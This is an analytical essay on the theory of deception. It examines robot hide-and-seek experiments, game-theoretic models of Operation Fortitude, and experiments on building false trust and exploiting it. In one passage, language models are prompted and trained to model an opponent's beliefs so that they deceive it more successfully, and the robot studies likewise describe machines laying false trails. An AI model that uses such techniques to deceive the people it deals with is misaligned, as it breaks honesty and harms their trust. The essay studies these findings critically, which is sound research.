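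The robot then multiplies each of the searcher's payoffs by the probability of the location in that column. The first three columns of numbers below are Wagner and Arkin's, and the last is the total for each row.

| | Robot on left | Robot in centre | Robot on right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Search left** | 0.3 | −0.3 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| **Search centre** | −0.3 | 0.3 | −9.3 | −9.3 |
| **Search right** | −0.3 | −0.3 | 9.3 | 8.6 |

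The totals are the searcher's expected payoffs. The payoff is still 10 for finding the robot and −10 for missing it, so the network has changed only the searcher's beliefs, as the muddy tracks did in the original hiding game.

Wagner and Arkin describe X in one place as the robot's location and in another as the corridor that the searcher will choose. The two are the same in their experiments because every corridor has the same payoffs, so the searcher does best to go wherever the robot most probably is. In the fuel-dump game the two would differ, because the soldier always searches area 1.

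### Eight kinds of searcher

Wagner and Arkin ran the simulation in MissionLab, a software package for designing and simulating robot missions. The hider chose one of three corridors at random, and the searcher could search only one. There were eight types of searcher, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision sensors, including a type with no sensors. The hider could leave heat, a sound or tracks, and a searcher without the matching sensor did not detect the signal.

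Before hiding, the robot asked the searcher zero to three questions, such as whether it had an infrared sensor, and the searcher always answered honestly. The questions stood in for a more realistic way of learning about an opponent, such as seeing that it has a camera or a microphone.

The hider escaped 78% of the time when it asked nothing and 95% of the time when it asked all three questions, with margins of error of 5 and 3 points. A searcher who picks a corridor at random misses the robot about 67% of the time, and the searchers without sensors did so at about that rate (66%). (Wagner and Arkin report thirty runs for each number of questions, but that few would give a margin of about 15 points on the 78%. The published margins fit about 240 runs, or thirty for each type of searcher.)

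If every searcher with a sensor always fell for the trick and the rest guessed, the hider would escape 7/8 + (1/8 × 2/3) of the time, or 96%. The fully informed robot was therefore about as successful as any robot could be. If a robot chose one kind of signal without knowing the searcher's sensors, the searcher would have the right sensor half the time. That robot should escape in 83% of games, slightly more than the 78% observed. By the same calculation, one question should raise this to 92% and two to 96%. The third should add nothing, because after two negative answers the robot will try the remaining signal whatever the third answer is.

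Searchers with one sensor fell for the deception significantly more often than those with none. Wagner and Arkin found no significant difference between one sensor and two, as the network would predict. A single cue that raises the probability of a corridor to 0.6 already makes that corridor the best choice, and further cues raise the probability without changing where the searcher goes.

The experiment supports the thesis that knowledge of the mark helps, but the knowledge it tested was narrow. Wagner and Arkin conclude that their results link deception to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. But the robot asked only about what the searcher could perceive. Its questions helped with the third of the five steps of deception, getting the signal received. The hider already knew how the searcher would interpret a signal and what it would do next, and this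 knowledge was the same in every run.

### Knocking over markers

The physical trial used WowWee's Rovio, a small wheeled robot with a webcam, as both hider and searcher. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places. A robot driving to a hiding place usually knocked some over, so the fallen markers were evidence of where it had gone. The hider sent a false signal by driving towards one hiding place until it was past the markers, then turning off to another.

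Each robot first drove to every hiding place ten times to learn what the markers meant. The table gives the share of trips on which each marker fell.

| Destination | Hider's trips: blue, red, green | Searcher's trips: blue, red, green |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Centre | 0.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.2 |

Suppose only the red marker is down. Calculated from the hider's own trips, the value for the centre is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, for the left 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1, and for the right 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.85 for the centre, 0.09 for the left and 0.06 for the right. Knocking over only the red marker is therefore a good false signal for a robot that plans to hide on the left or right.

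Wagner and Arkin print 0.94, 0.06 and 0 for the same pattern and present them as the hider's expectation, but those figures follow from the searcher's trips. The error doesn't affect the prediction here, since the centre is most likely either way, but it reveals a weakness in the method. The hider uses its own driving as a stand-in for the searcher's beliefs, even though the two robots had different experiences. If the red and green markers were both down, the network would give the right a probability of 1 using the hider's data, but would give that probability to the centre using the searcher's, because it treats anything that never happened in ten trips as impossible.

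The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials. In all five failures, it left the wrong signal. In two of them, it tried to signal the centre but missed every marker. The searcher's data link an untouched course to a hider on the right, so the hider was presumably there. In the other three, it accidentally hit a marker that gave away its real position. It left the wrong signal in seven trials altogether, but escaped by luck in two of them.

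The 75% success rate is weak evidence that the signals worked, because a searcher that simply guessed would miss the robot in at least 15 of 20 trials about 30% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the searcher went to the wrong place all 13 times the hider knocked over the right markers, which guessing would produce only about once in 200 attempts. But the searcher's program always sent it to the most probable location, so a correctly placed signal was almost certain to fool it. The trial therefore mainly tested whether a cheap robot could learn the signals and drive accurately enough to send them. In Georgia Tech's September 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, Wagner conceded that the results "weren't perfect" and said they demonstrated that real robots could learn and use deceptive signals in a noisy environment.

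### A single game against a trusting searcher

Wagner and Arkin did not let either robot revise its model of the other between games, because they feared the experiment would otherwise turn into a competition between machine-learning algorithms. They varied the searchers in the simulation so that no single strategy would work best against all of them.

Wagner and Arkin also did not test a control algorithm. They argued that robot deception was a new field without established measures, and that a significant improvement over a control might only mean that the control was weak. This is a reasonable ground for not claiming that the algorithm is better than others, but it leaves open whether the matrices contributed anything. When all corridors have the same payoffs, the whole procedure amounts to telling the robot to pick any corridor except its own and leave a cue there that the searcher can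 sense. A robot with that instruction and the same information about the searcher's sensors should have done just as well. To show that the matrices helped, they would have needed corridors of unequal value.

The robot learned the meaning of its signals and, in the simulation, which sensors the searcher had. Wagner and Arkin fixed in advance the payoffs of plus and minus 10, the constants, the searcher's way of choosing and the kind of false signal the robot could send. They say that how a robot might learn to deceive in the first place remains an open question.

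As in the original hiding game, the fixed payoffs affect whether a false trail is worth laying, but not where the searcher goes. With payoffs of ±10, a robot that escapes with probability s averages 20s − 10. That is 3.3 if it sends no signal and the searcher guesses, 5.6 if it deceives a searcher it knows nothing about, and 9 if it knows all the sensors. If laying a trail reduces the payoff by 3, it is worthwhile for the informed robot, which gains 5.7 by deceiving, but not for the uninformed one, which gains 2.3. With payoffs of ±20, it would be worthwhile for both. The experiments give no reason to prefer either pair of numbers, and the algorithm never subtracts anything for sending a signal.

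The searcher's trust was fixed too. Wagner and Arkin mention that suspicion can start a regress, in which the searcher knows that mud trails are fake and the robot knows that the searcher knows, but they did not explore a searcher that models the robot. With three corridors, a searcher who knew that the trail was false could rule out one corridor and would find the robot half the time instead of a third of the time.

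Single games leave out some factors that later researchers have considered. In *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception*, Huang and Zhu (2019) argue that a robot should consider the other party's rationality, and that one deception can affect later stages of an encounter. They model deception as a multistage game in which each robot has private information.

*Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. An agent crosses a grid towards one of five possible goals, and an observer sees roughly the first half of the route and guesses the goal. After each of 400 rounds, the observer learns the answer and updates its model. An existing method for planning misleading routes did well at first, because the observer had trained on honest ones. But its routes kept much the same shape, and the observer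 came to recognise the goal early on. Cao and colleagues' agent, which also adjusted to how the observer learned, did better but took slightly longer routes. A success rate from a single game, like Wagner and Arkin's 95%, is therefore weak evidence of how long the same trick would keep working.

### Predicting suspicion and attention

In Wagner's later work on spoken lies, the robot also had to predict whether the mark would challenge its signal, which the hiding robot never had to do. In a harder version of the card game, the person could challenge the robot's announcement. A person who caught a lie gained a bonus of 20 points and the robot lost 20, but a person who made a mistaken challenge lost 20. The person always guessed the colour correctly, so the robot had a reason to lie in every round. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green doctors'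 uniforms 20%, but the robot started without this information.

Wagner compared three robots over 24 rounds, six with each of four people. One assumed everybody was 50% likely to challenge. Another learned about each person separately. The third also learned to associate uniforms with behaviour, and applied these associations to people it had not met.

| What the robot learned | Lied to likely challengers | Lied to unlikely challengers | Total score |
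|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | −240 |
| Individuals | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Individuals and uniforms | 25% | 92% | −160 |

The robot mainly learned when not to lie. Most of the gain came from applying what it had learned from earlier people to strangers, because with only six rounds per person, a robot that starts afresh each time has to get caught before it learns anything. Wagner had made the uniforms reliable guides to behaviour, so this form of stereotyping was likely to help. Ordinary clothes would be less informative. The points were again fixed in advance, but the robot was estimating how a mark would respond to a lie, which is closer to theory of mind than a list of sensors is.

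Knowing which sensors a mark has may not be enough to predict what it will perceive. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) studies a player who can't use every sensor at once and picks those that matter most for its decisions, given how it expects its opponent to behave. In one example, a defender guards a line that an attacker wants to cross as far from the defender as possible. The defender chooses to track the attacker's vertical position, so the attacker can move sideways unnoticed. Because the defender chooses its sensors based on its expectations, it may never collect the observations that would prove them wrong. Wagner and Arkin's hider needs to know what the searcher can sense so that the searcher will detect its false signal, whereas this attacker needs to know what the defender is ignoring so that it can hide its real movements.

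The best evidence that modelling a mark's beliefs improves deception comes from language models. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) had one model protect a secret from another that already had part of it. For example, the attacker might start with the information that Diana works in the Operations division and try to find out her department and team. The defender had to persuade the attacker of a false answer without being told which part of the secret it had. Naming a team from the wrong division would reduce the attacker's trust, and the attacker ended the conversation if its trust reached zero.

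When prompted to reason about the attacker's beliefs, Gemini 3 Pro fooled attackers with such prior knowledge 34% of the time, GPT-5.4 27% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B 13%. Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B, rewarding it only for correctly identifying what the attacker had known at the start, and its success at fooling attackers rose from 13% to 41%. Training it only to fool attackers instead raised its accuracy about their knowledge from 13% to 35%. The correlation between the two abilities averaged 0.92 across six defence methods and four kinds of attacker.

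The training result is stronger evidence than the correlation because the experiment changed one ability and measured the effect on the other. It also goes further than the hide-and-seek simulation, in which the robot got honest answers to direct questions. The trained defenders learned to ask questions that revealed what the attacker already knew, and to notice when the attacker had become distrustful.

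## The Allied landing of 1944: deceiving an opponent who expects lies

Unlike Wagner and Arkin's searcher, which always trusted the trail, the German high command in 1944 had good reason to distrust what it saw of the Allies' preparations, yet the Allies misled it. The Allies had two natural places to land in France, the Pas de Calais and Normandy. They chose Normandy and tried to make the Germans expect Calais, in a plan called Operation Fortitude. The plan, described in Hendricks and McAfee's *Feints* (2006), used an invented army group under General Patton, plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks, rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary, coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept, and false information for known enemy agents. Nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landing because the high command thought the Normandy landing was the feint.

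It is less clear how firmly the Germans had expected the attack to come at Calais. The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* quotes an intelligence brief from the day before the landing, which named the whole front between the Scheldt estuary in Holland and Normandy as the most probable place of attack.

The economist Vincent Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, finds two puzzles in this episode. Why would anyone be fooled by an enemy's message that takes almost no effort to fake? And if the Allies expected the trick to work, why didn't they feint at Normandy and land at Calais, the better prize?

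### A free message between enemies

The model that Crawford built to answer these questions appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2003. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, an earlier set of lecture slides, gives its payoffs:

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | Allies 0, Germans 0 | Allies a, Germans −a |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | Allies 1, Germans −1 | Allies 0, Germans 0 |

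The number a is greater than 1 (1.4 in Crawford's example) because Calais is closer to England and so easier to attack. Before the attack, the Allies announce "Calais" or "Normandy". This announcement represents the dummy tanks and radio traffic. It is what economists call cheap talk, because it doesn't bind the Allies or directly affect the payoffs.

Suppose the Allies announce that they will attack Calais, and the Germans believe them and defend it. The Allies should then attack Normandy. Germans who foresee this should defend Normandy, so the Allies should attack Calais after all. Germans who foresee that should defend Calais, as they did at the start, so thinking four steps ahead leads a general to the same plan as not thinking ahead at all.

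In equilibrium, this regress ends because each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the Germans defend Calais 7 times in 12, the Allies average 1.4 × 5/12 = 0.58 by attacking Calais and 1 × 7/12 = 0.58 by attacking Normandy, so they cannot gain by thinking one step further. If the Allies attack Calais 5 times in 12, the Germans lose 0.58 on average whichever place they defend. The Allies attack Calais, the easier target, less than half the time because the Germans defend it more often.

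The announcement doesn't change this. If it carried information about the target, the Germans could use it to reduce their average loss. One side's gain is the other's loss, so that would hurt the Allies, who would do better to make the announcement uninformative. So in every equilibrium the Germans ignore the announcement, as the soldier in the hiding game ignores the tracks. In standard theory, the Allies can make a false announcement but can't deceive the Germans with it.

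Crawford (2005), in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, complains that this offers little useful advice, because both attacks are equally good against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. He also doubts that the equilibrium describes how people behave in a new situation. Tennis players can learn from hundreds of serves how often to aim left or right, and equilibrium often predicts experienced players well. Generals planning a unique invasion have to work out the equilibrium by reasoning, and Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, argues that even people who can follow such reasoning may doubt that their opponents can.

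### Players who stop thinking early

Crawford resolves the regress by assuming that most players stop after a few steps of reasoning. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A sender who expects to be believed lies. A receiver who expects a lie inverts the message, defending Normandy on hearing "Calais" and Calais on hearing "Normandy". A sender who expects inversion tells the truth again, and so on. However many steps they take, these senders are either liars or truth-tellers, and the receivers are either believers or inverters.

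Nearly all of these senders expect to fool the Germans, so they attack Calais, the more valuable target. The liars announce Normandy, and the truth-tellers announce Calais.

Crawford uses an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* to show why a theory of deception should include truth-tellers. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, lights campfires along the Huarong Road and waits there in ambush. Cao Cao has read that an army should make a show of force where it is weak, so he takes the fires as a sign that the road is clear, and Kongming catches him. The fires truthfully signaled where Kongming was, but they misled Cao Cao because he expected a lie. The novel is useful to Crawford because it reports both generals' thoughts, which historical records of battles seldom do, though it is evidence of how a novelist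 imagined generals.

The model also has sophisticated players on both sides. They know the payoffs and the proportions of each type, and they choose their best responses, but they cannot tell which type they are facing in a particular encounter.

These additions change the game between the sophisticated players. A sophisticated German now treats the message "Calais" as evidence about what type of sender would have sent it, rather than as a statement about the target.

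### When sophisticated players are a minority

Suppose half the possible Allied commanders are liars, a quarter are truth-tellers and a quarter are sophisticated. Of the possible German commanders, half are believers, a quarter are inverters and a quarter are sophisticated. Calais is again worth 1.4.

If a sophisticated German hears "Normandy", he is probably facing a liar who will attack Calais, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender may be a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a sophisticated Ally, who may be feinting. Even if every sophisticated Ally is feinting, the sender is equally likely to be either type. The German then loses 0.5 on average if he defends Calais, because half the time he loses 1, and 0.7 on average if he defends Normandy. He therefore defends Calais whatever he hears.

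A sophisticated Ally can work this out, and has four plans to choose from:

| Announcement | Attack | Germans who leave the target undefended | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | believers and sophisticated, 75% | 0.75 |
| Normandy | Calais | believers, 50% | 0.70 |
| Normandy | Normandy | inverters and sophisticated, 50% | 0.50 |
| Calais | Calais | inverters, 25% | 0.35 |

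The best plan is the one the Allies followed in 1944. The equilibrium is in pure strategies, so no sophisticated player randomises. The sophisticated Ally gets 0.75, compared with 0.58 under standard theory. His best honest plan gives him 0.50, so the feint is worth making as long as it reduces his payoff by less than 0.25.

Most of this comes from believers, who lose 0.95 on average because liars catch them at Calais and sophisticated Allies catch them at Normandy. Inverters lose 0.35 and sophisticated Germans lose 0.25, both less than they would lose without messages.

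A sophisticated German may rationally leave Normandy open even though he knows that a sophisticated Ally would land there, because he has to guard against the more numerous Allies who are heading for Calais. Crawford's answer to his first puzzle is that a free message can deceive a rational commander because he accepts a loss in some encounters to avoid larger losses in others.

### When sophisticated players are the majority

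Now suppose that 70% of the commanders on each side are sophisticated. On the Allied side 20% are liars and 10% truth-tellers, and on the German side 20% are believers and 10% inverters.

The previous plan fails. If every sophisticated Ally announced Calais and attacked Normandy, seven out of eight Allies making that announcement would land there, so sophisticated Germans would defend it. Any other fixed plan fails for a similar reason, so the sophisticated players have to randomise.

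Sophisticated players offset the habits of everyone else. Liars and truth-tellers, who together make up 30% of the Allies, always attack Calais. If the sophisticated Allies attack Calais one time in six, the overall rate is 0.3 + 0.7/6, or 5/12, as in the game without messages. They also have to send the two announcements in proportions that keep the rate at 5/12 after each. Sophisticated Germans similarly defend Normandy about 45% of the time after hearing "Calais" and 31% after hearing "Normandy". Adding the inverters in the first case and the believers in the second brings the total rate of defending Normandy to 5/12 after either message.

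Every Allied type then averages 0.58, and every German type loses the same amount. Believers are as credulous as before, but nobody can exploit this, because a plan that deceives them fails against too many sophisticated Germans.

When a is 1.4, this full protection requires believers to make up less than 5/12 of the Germans. If there are more, the believers alone leave Calais undefended too often after hearing "Normandy", and the sophisticated Germans can't make up for them. There must also be more than 1.4 sophisticated Allies for every truth-teller, or a German who hears "Calais" will defend it. Crawford notes that sophisticated players can protect the others even when well under 100% of players are sophisticated.

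Under Wagner and Arkin's rule, the Allies should deceive in both examples. Both have the same payoffs, which give an interdependence (α) of about 0.97 and a correspondence (β) of −1. But the feint gains 0.25 over honesty in the first example and nothing in the second.

Sophisticated players earn more than the rest in the first example and the same in the second. Crawford suggests that if successful ways of playing spread, the share of sophisticated players will grow until it is large enough that everyone earns the same. Some credulous players could then survive indefinitely.

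### Why not land at Calais?

Return to the first example and compare the two feints. Write rb, ri and rs for the shares of believers, inverters and sophisticated players among the Germans. Announcing Calais and landing at Normandy brings the Allies rb + rs, because believers and sophisticated Germans are both at Calais. Announcing Normandy and landing at Calais brings a × rb, since it works only on believers but pays more for each one. Normandy is the better landing place if

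rb + rs > a × rb, or equivalently rs > (a − 1) × rb.

When a is 1.4, there must be at least 40 sophisticated Germans for every 100 believers. That answers the second puzzle. Sophisticated Germans guard Calais whatever the Allies announce, so Allies who land in Normandy benefit from their caution as well as from the believers' mistake.

If sophisticated Germans are rarer than this, the Allies should feint at Normandy and land at Calais. Suppose 80% of the Germans are believers, 10% are inverters and 10% are sophisticated. Landing at Calais then has an expected payoff of 1.12, compared with 0.90 for Normandy. Crawford's 2001 slides include this case, which he called "reverse Fortitude" and considered perhaps less realistic.

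In his 2019 and 2024 lectures, Crawford makes the stronger claim that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated senders trying for the bigger prize. He argues that an Ally who departed from such a plan by announcing Calais would convince sophisticated Germans that he was unsophisticated. They would then defend Calais, and the Ally would want to land at Normandy. This is true in the example with 80% believers, but the Ally would get 0.90 by departing and 1.12 by keeping to the plan, so he has no reason to depart. The 2001 version is right, and the answer to the second puzzle depends on how many Germans were sophisticated.

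### What the planner has to know in advance

To use this model, a planner needs the value of a and the proportions of types on both sides. The announcement must have an obvious literal meaning, or there would be nothing to believe or invert. The sophisticated players on each side must also know all of this and know that their counterparts know it.

The choice of announcement is less sensitive to the value of *a* than the rest of the advice. Once the Allies have chosen a target, lying about it is better than telling the truth whenever believers outnumber inverters. The value of *a* can change how much the lie is worth, but not whether it helps. If inverters are more common, the Allies should announce their real target, as Kongming did.

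The choice of landing place is much more sensitive to small changes in the numbers. In the first example, when a is 1.4, the feint with a landing at Normandy brings 0.75 and the one with a landing at Calais brings 0.70. They tie at 1.5, and at 1.6 the Allies should land at Calais. A small error about the Germans has the same effect. If 55% are believers and 20% sophisticated, instead of 50% and 25%, landing at Calais brings 0.77 and landing at Normandy still brings 0.75. A staff officer could probably not have measured either quantity that precisely.

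Crawford's own figures also allow only a narrow range. He assumes three believers for every inverter and three liars for every truth-teller. With a at 1.4, the feint at Calais is then a pure equilibrium if believers make up less than 58% of the Germans and sophisticated players less than 26% of the Allies, ranges he calls plausible. But given his ratio of believers to inverters, believers stay below 58% only if at least 23% of the Germans are sophisticated. He counts it as a strength that the model needs no unexplained difference in sophistication between the two sides. That is true, but if the two sides are equally sophisticated, the sophisticated share of each has to lie between 23% and 26%. If Calais is worth twice as much as Normandy, no common share meets both conditions.

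Crawford argues that people could learn the proportions from many loosely similar conflicts, because the proportions describe general habits of thought. The experiments he cites offer some support. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 people play 16 guessing games without feedback, and tracked which information the players looked up. The researchers could reliably classify how 52 players reasoned. Of these, 27 reasoned one step beyond a naive guess about the other player, 13 reasoned two steps and 10 played the equilibrium. At most one was sophisticated in Crawford's sense.

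This supports the idea that most people stop reasoning early, but it fits poorly with his account of 1944. If only one German in a hundred were sophisticated and believers outnumbered inverters, the Allies should have landed at Calais unless it was worth barely more than Normandy. Generals may well be more sophisticated than experimental subjects, but nobody derived the proportions for generals from these games, which involved no messages.

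The landing is weak evidence for the model. In the first example, only sophisticated Allies land in Normandy, so the chance of a Normandy landing with the Germans at Calais is 0.25 × 0.75, or 19%. The chance is higher in the standard equilibrium, at 7/12 × 7/12, or 34%. In standard theory, though, this outcome is luck, and the Allies have no reason to stage a feint.

### Feints that cost something

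Hendricks and McAfee explain Fortitude without assuming that any players are unsophisticated. In their model, an attacker divides a fixed stock of resources between two places, one of which is the real target. The defender sees a signal that points to one of them, and the more the attacker puts into a place, the more likely the signal is to point there. Resources spent on the feint contribute little to the real attack.

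Because feints use up resources, the defender cannot ignore the signal. If he did, the attacker would stop making feints, the signal would become accurate, and the defender would have to start heeding it. So in equilibrium the defender shifts resources towards the place the signal indicates, and the attacker sometimes misleads him.

The size of the feint depends on how revealing the defender's signal is. If the signal is noisy, the attacker always makes a small feint and puts most of his resources into the real target. If it is revealing, small feints don't work, so he randomises between no feint and one that uses more than half his resources. In that case, an even more revealing signal can help the attacker, because the defender is more likely to notice a large feint.

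Crawford raised three objections to an earlier version of Hendricks and McAfee's paper. First, he argued that faking an army takes few resources compared with moving a real one. Second, Hendricks and McAfee treat the two places as interchangeable, so they can't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and not at Normandy. Third, a one-off invasion is a poor setting for finely balanced randomising. The second objection is the strongest. The first is less convincing, because parts of the operation used real resources. Hendricks and McAfee report that the Allies dropped two bombs at Calais for every one at Normandy, even after the invasion had begun.

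Their model does show that deception doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Hespanha's *Application and Value of Deception* reaches the same conclusion about games between strictly rational players. Standard theory rules out successful lies only between rational players who have opposed interests, know each other to be rational, and can send any message without directly affecting their payoffs.

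### Other accounts of gullibility

People are more trusting than equilibrium predicts, even when told that the sender's interests differ from theirs. Crawford describes an experiment by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver wanted to match the true number, and the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher. When the difference was 2, equilibrium predicts that receivers will ignore the report and choose 3. The senders exaggerated, but their reports still rose with the true number, and the receivers discounted the reports too little.

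Crawford again explains this by proposing that people start from the literal meaning and take only a few steps away from it. A sender who wants 2 more than the truth adds 2, a receiver who expects this subtracts 2, a sender who expects that adds 4, and so on, within the limits of the scale. Each player's choice stays tied to the truth, whereas equilibrium reasoning would remove that tie completely.

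His 2019 lecture also lists explanations that he did not pursue. One is that a receiver may not know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy, so an enemy can build a reputation for honesty by telling the truth until a lie is worth losing it. Another, from research on fake news, is that people may value a story for reasons other than its accuracy. In other models, two groups can update rationally on the same information and end up disagreeing more because they began with different beliefs, though Crawford notes that this is not strictly gullibility.

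A closer rival is informational naivety, which Crawford discusses in his 2024 lecture. A naive person doesn't ask what another party's willingness to act reveals about what that party knows. Isabelle Brocas and colleagues tested this with a bet in which one of three states, A, B or C, was equally likely. If both players bet, they received these amounts, and otherwise each received 10:

| | State A | State B | State C |
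|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| **Player 2** | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 1 learned only whether the state was C, and player 2 only whether it was A. In state A, player 2 knows that betting pays her nothing, so she refuses. If player 1 knows that the state is A or B, the bet can therefore go ahead only in B, where it pays him 5, so he should refuse too. If player 2 knows that the state is B or C, the bet can then go ahead only in C, where it pays her 5, so she should also refuse. No bet should therefore take place, but half the subjects were willing to bet.

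Nobody in this game sends a message, so literal meaning can't have misled the players. Crawford again uses a model of limited steps, but this time starts from an opponent who bets at random, regardless of what he knows. Crawford therefore has to choose a different starting point for each setting, using truthfulness when there are messages and random choice when there are none. The model's predictions depend on that choice as well as on the payoffs.

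The approach extends beyond two commanders. *Rational and Boundedly Rational Behavior in Sender-receiver Games* (Landi and Colucci, 2006) replaces the single receiver with a population that decides by majority vote, and relates the model to Osama bin Laden's message before the 2004 US presidential election. All of the model's pure equilibria are consistent with a sender who misleads the voters.

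## Misleading an opponent who learns from past behaviour

The German commanders in Crawford's model face each Allied commander once, so they can judge an announcement only by what they know of commanders in general. A mark who deals with the same deceiver repeatedly can also judge by the deceiver's record, which the deceiver can shape. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, borrow an example from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A waiter named Vincent served large dinner parties. Whatever starter the first guest chose, Vincent said that it was not the best that evening and suggested a cheaper one. Having won the guests' trust, he later recommended the most expensive wine.

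The guests could take the cheap starter as a sign of Vincent's character, count it as one more piece of good advice, or ask what a waiter who hoped to sell expensive wine would have done. Researchers have modelled targets who reason in each of these ways, and the deceiver's best plan is different for each.

### Judging character by averages

In Ettinger and Jehiel's 2010 theory, the target of the deception knows how often each kind of person behaves well, but not when. Ettinger and Jehiel present this as a version of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underrate how much a person's behaviour depends on the situation. In a 1977 experiment, one person in each pair wrote difficult quiz questions for the other. The people answering judged themselves less able than their questioners, even though the questioners had drawn on their own specialised knowledge.

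The theory groups situations into analogy classes, which are sets of situations that a player lumps together. Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives the general definition. If an opponent reaches situation n with probability P(n) and takes some action there with probability s(n), the player expects that action throughout the class with frequency

Σ P(n)·s(n) / Σ P(n),

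where both sums run over the situations in the class. An equilibrium then has three requirements:

1. These averages are correct.
2. Each player chooses a best response, assuming that the others follow the class average in every situation in the class.
3. A player who distinguishes between kinds of opponent uses Bayes' rule and the averages to update the probability of facing each kind.

The mark's only error is to apply an average to a situation in which people behave differently.

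*Towards a theory of deception*, the 2005 working paper, has a simple example of building trust and then exploiting it. An employee works or shirks on the first day. The employer then decides whether to control him or trust him for two more days. A controlled employee does best to work on both. The main payoffs are:

| | Employee | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| **First day:** works | 0 | 1 |
| **First day:** shirks | 1 | 0 |
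| **Controlled:** works both days | 2 | 2 |
| **Trusted:** works both days | 1 | 3 |
| **Trusted:** works one day | 2 | 2 |
| **Trusted:** shirks both days | 4 | 0 |

An employer who understands the game knows that any employee he trusts will shirk, so he controls every employee. The employee gains nothing by working on the first day, so he shirks and ends with 3.

Now suppose two thirds of employees are "coarse", meaning they don't see that their first day affects the employer's decision. The other third are rational. The employer knows how often each kind works overall, but not on which days. In equilibrium, coarse employees shirk on the first day and then work for two days under control, so they work two thirds of the time. Rational employees work on the first day, win the employer's trust and then shirk for two days, so they work one third of the time.

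When the employer sees an employee work on the first day, he calculates the odds of a coarse employee against a rational one as (2/3 × 2/3) to (1/3 × 1/3), or 4 to 1. He concludes that the employee is probably coarse, the harder-working kind. But coarse employees never work on the first day, so the employee is certainly rational.

The rational employee gives up 1 on the first day and gets 4 instead of 2 afterwards, so the deception gains him 1 overall. But this gain depends on a very close decision by the employer, who expects 2.02 from trusting the employee and 2 from controlling him. If control were worth 2.05, the employer would choose it and the employee would have wasted a day's work.

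Economists usually explain reputation by the value of commitment. For instance, a firm gains if others believe it will always fight a price war. Commitment has no value in a zero-sum game, because a rational opponent can guarantee a certain result whatever the other side does. The working paper shows that a false reputation can still benefit a player in such a game. In its two-round example, the mark could limit her average loss to 7.8 by randomising. The deceiver gives up half a point in the first round to look like a coarse player, then wins 7 in the second. The mark loses 10 on average, even though she chooses what looks best to her. In Crawford's model, only players with fixed habits can do worse than the guaranteed result.

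The theory also explains a bargaining tactic. In the working paper's version, two parties divide a pie of 400 by taking turns to concede 100. Either can instead call a mediator, who splits what is left equally and charges the caller 7% of it. Neither wants to make the last concession, so rational parties never start conceding. The first party calls the mediator at once and gets 172, and the other gets 200.

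Suppose instead that one third of first parties are coarse and concede at every turn. The rational ones concede once, then call the mediator. The second party knows only that coarse opponents always concede and rational ones concede half the time. She takes the first concession as evidence that her opponent is coarse and puts the chance of another at three quarters. She therefore expects 232 if she concedes in return, compared with 229 if she calls the mediator immediately. The true chance is one third, so she averages only 214, while the rational first party gets 186 instead of 172. An early concession can therefore mislead an opponent into conceding, though the game also has an equilibrium in which nobody concedes.

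### Four truths and a lie

Ettinger and Jehiel tested the theory in Paris between 2007 and 2019, with 417 subjects. In each of 20 rounds, a sender saw a number, 0 or 1, and reported it truthfully or falsely. The receiver then chose any value from 0 to 1 and learned the true number. The sender earned the square of the receiver's error, and the receiver earned 1 minus that amount, so the sender wanted the receiver to be as wrong as possible. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

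In the standard sessions, two of the ten senders were machines that always told the truth. Receivers knew this, and knew that human senders lied half the time on average. The software enforced this average by giving each human sender 9, 10 or 11 lies to use up. Receivers were not told what the human senders wanted.

Consider a coarse receiver, who assumes that human senders are equally likely to lie in every round. The chance that such a sender would tell the truth four times running is 1 in 16. After four true reports, the receiver puts the probability of a human sender at

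(0.8/16) / (0.8/16 + 0.2) = 0.2,

and the probability of a lie in the fifth round at half of that, or 0.1. If the report is 1, he chooses 0.9. If it is a lie, the sender earns 5 × 0.9², or 4.05.

Over the first five rounds, telling four truths and then lying earns the sender 4.41 against this receiver. Lying in the first round earns 2.36, because it reveals that the sender is human and the receiver chooses one half from then on. By the same arithmetic, saving the lie for the fifth round is better if that round counts more than about 1.3 times as much as the others.

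Receivers who understood the senders' strategy would expect the trick. In the standard equilibrium, 14% of human senders use it, and they earn no more than the rest. But in the standard sessions, 28% used it, and they earned 361 points over the first five rounds (at 100 points to the unit), compared with 292 for senders who lied earlier.

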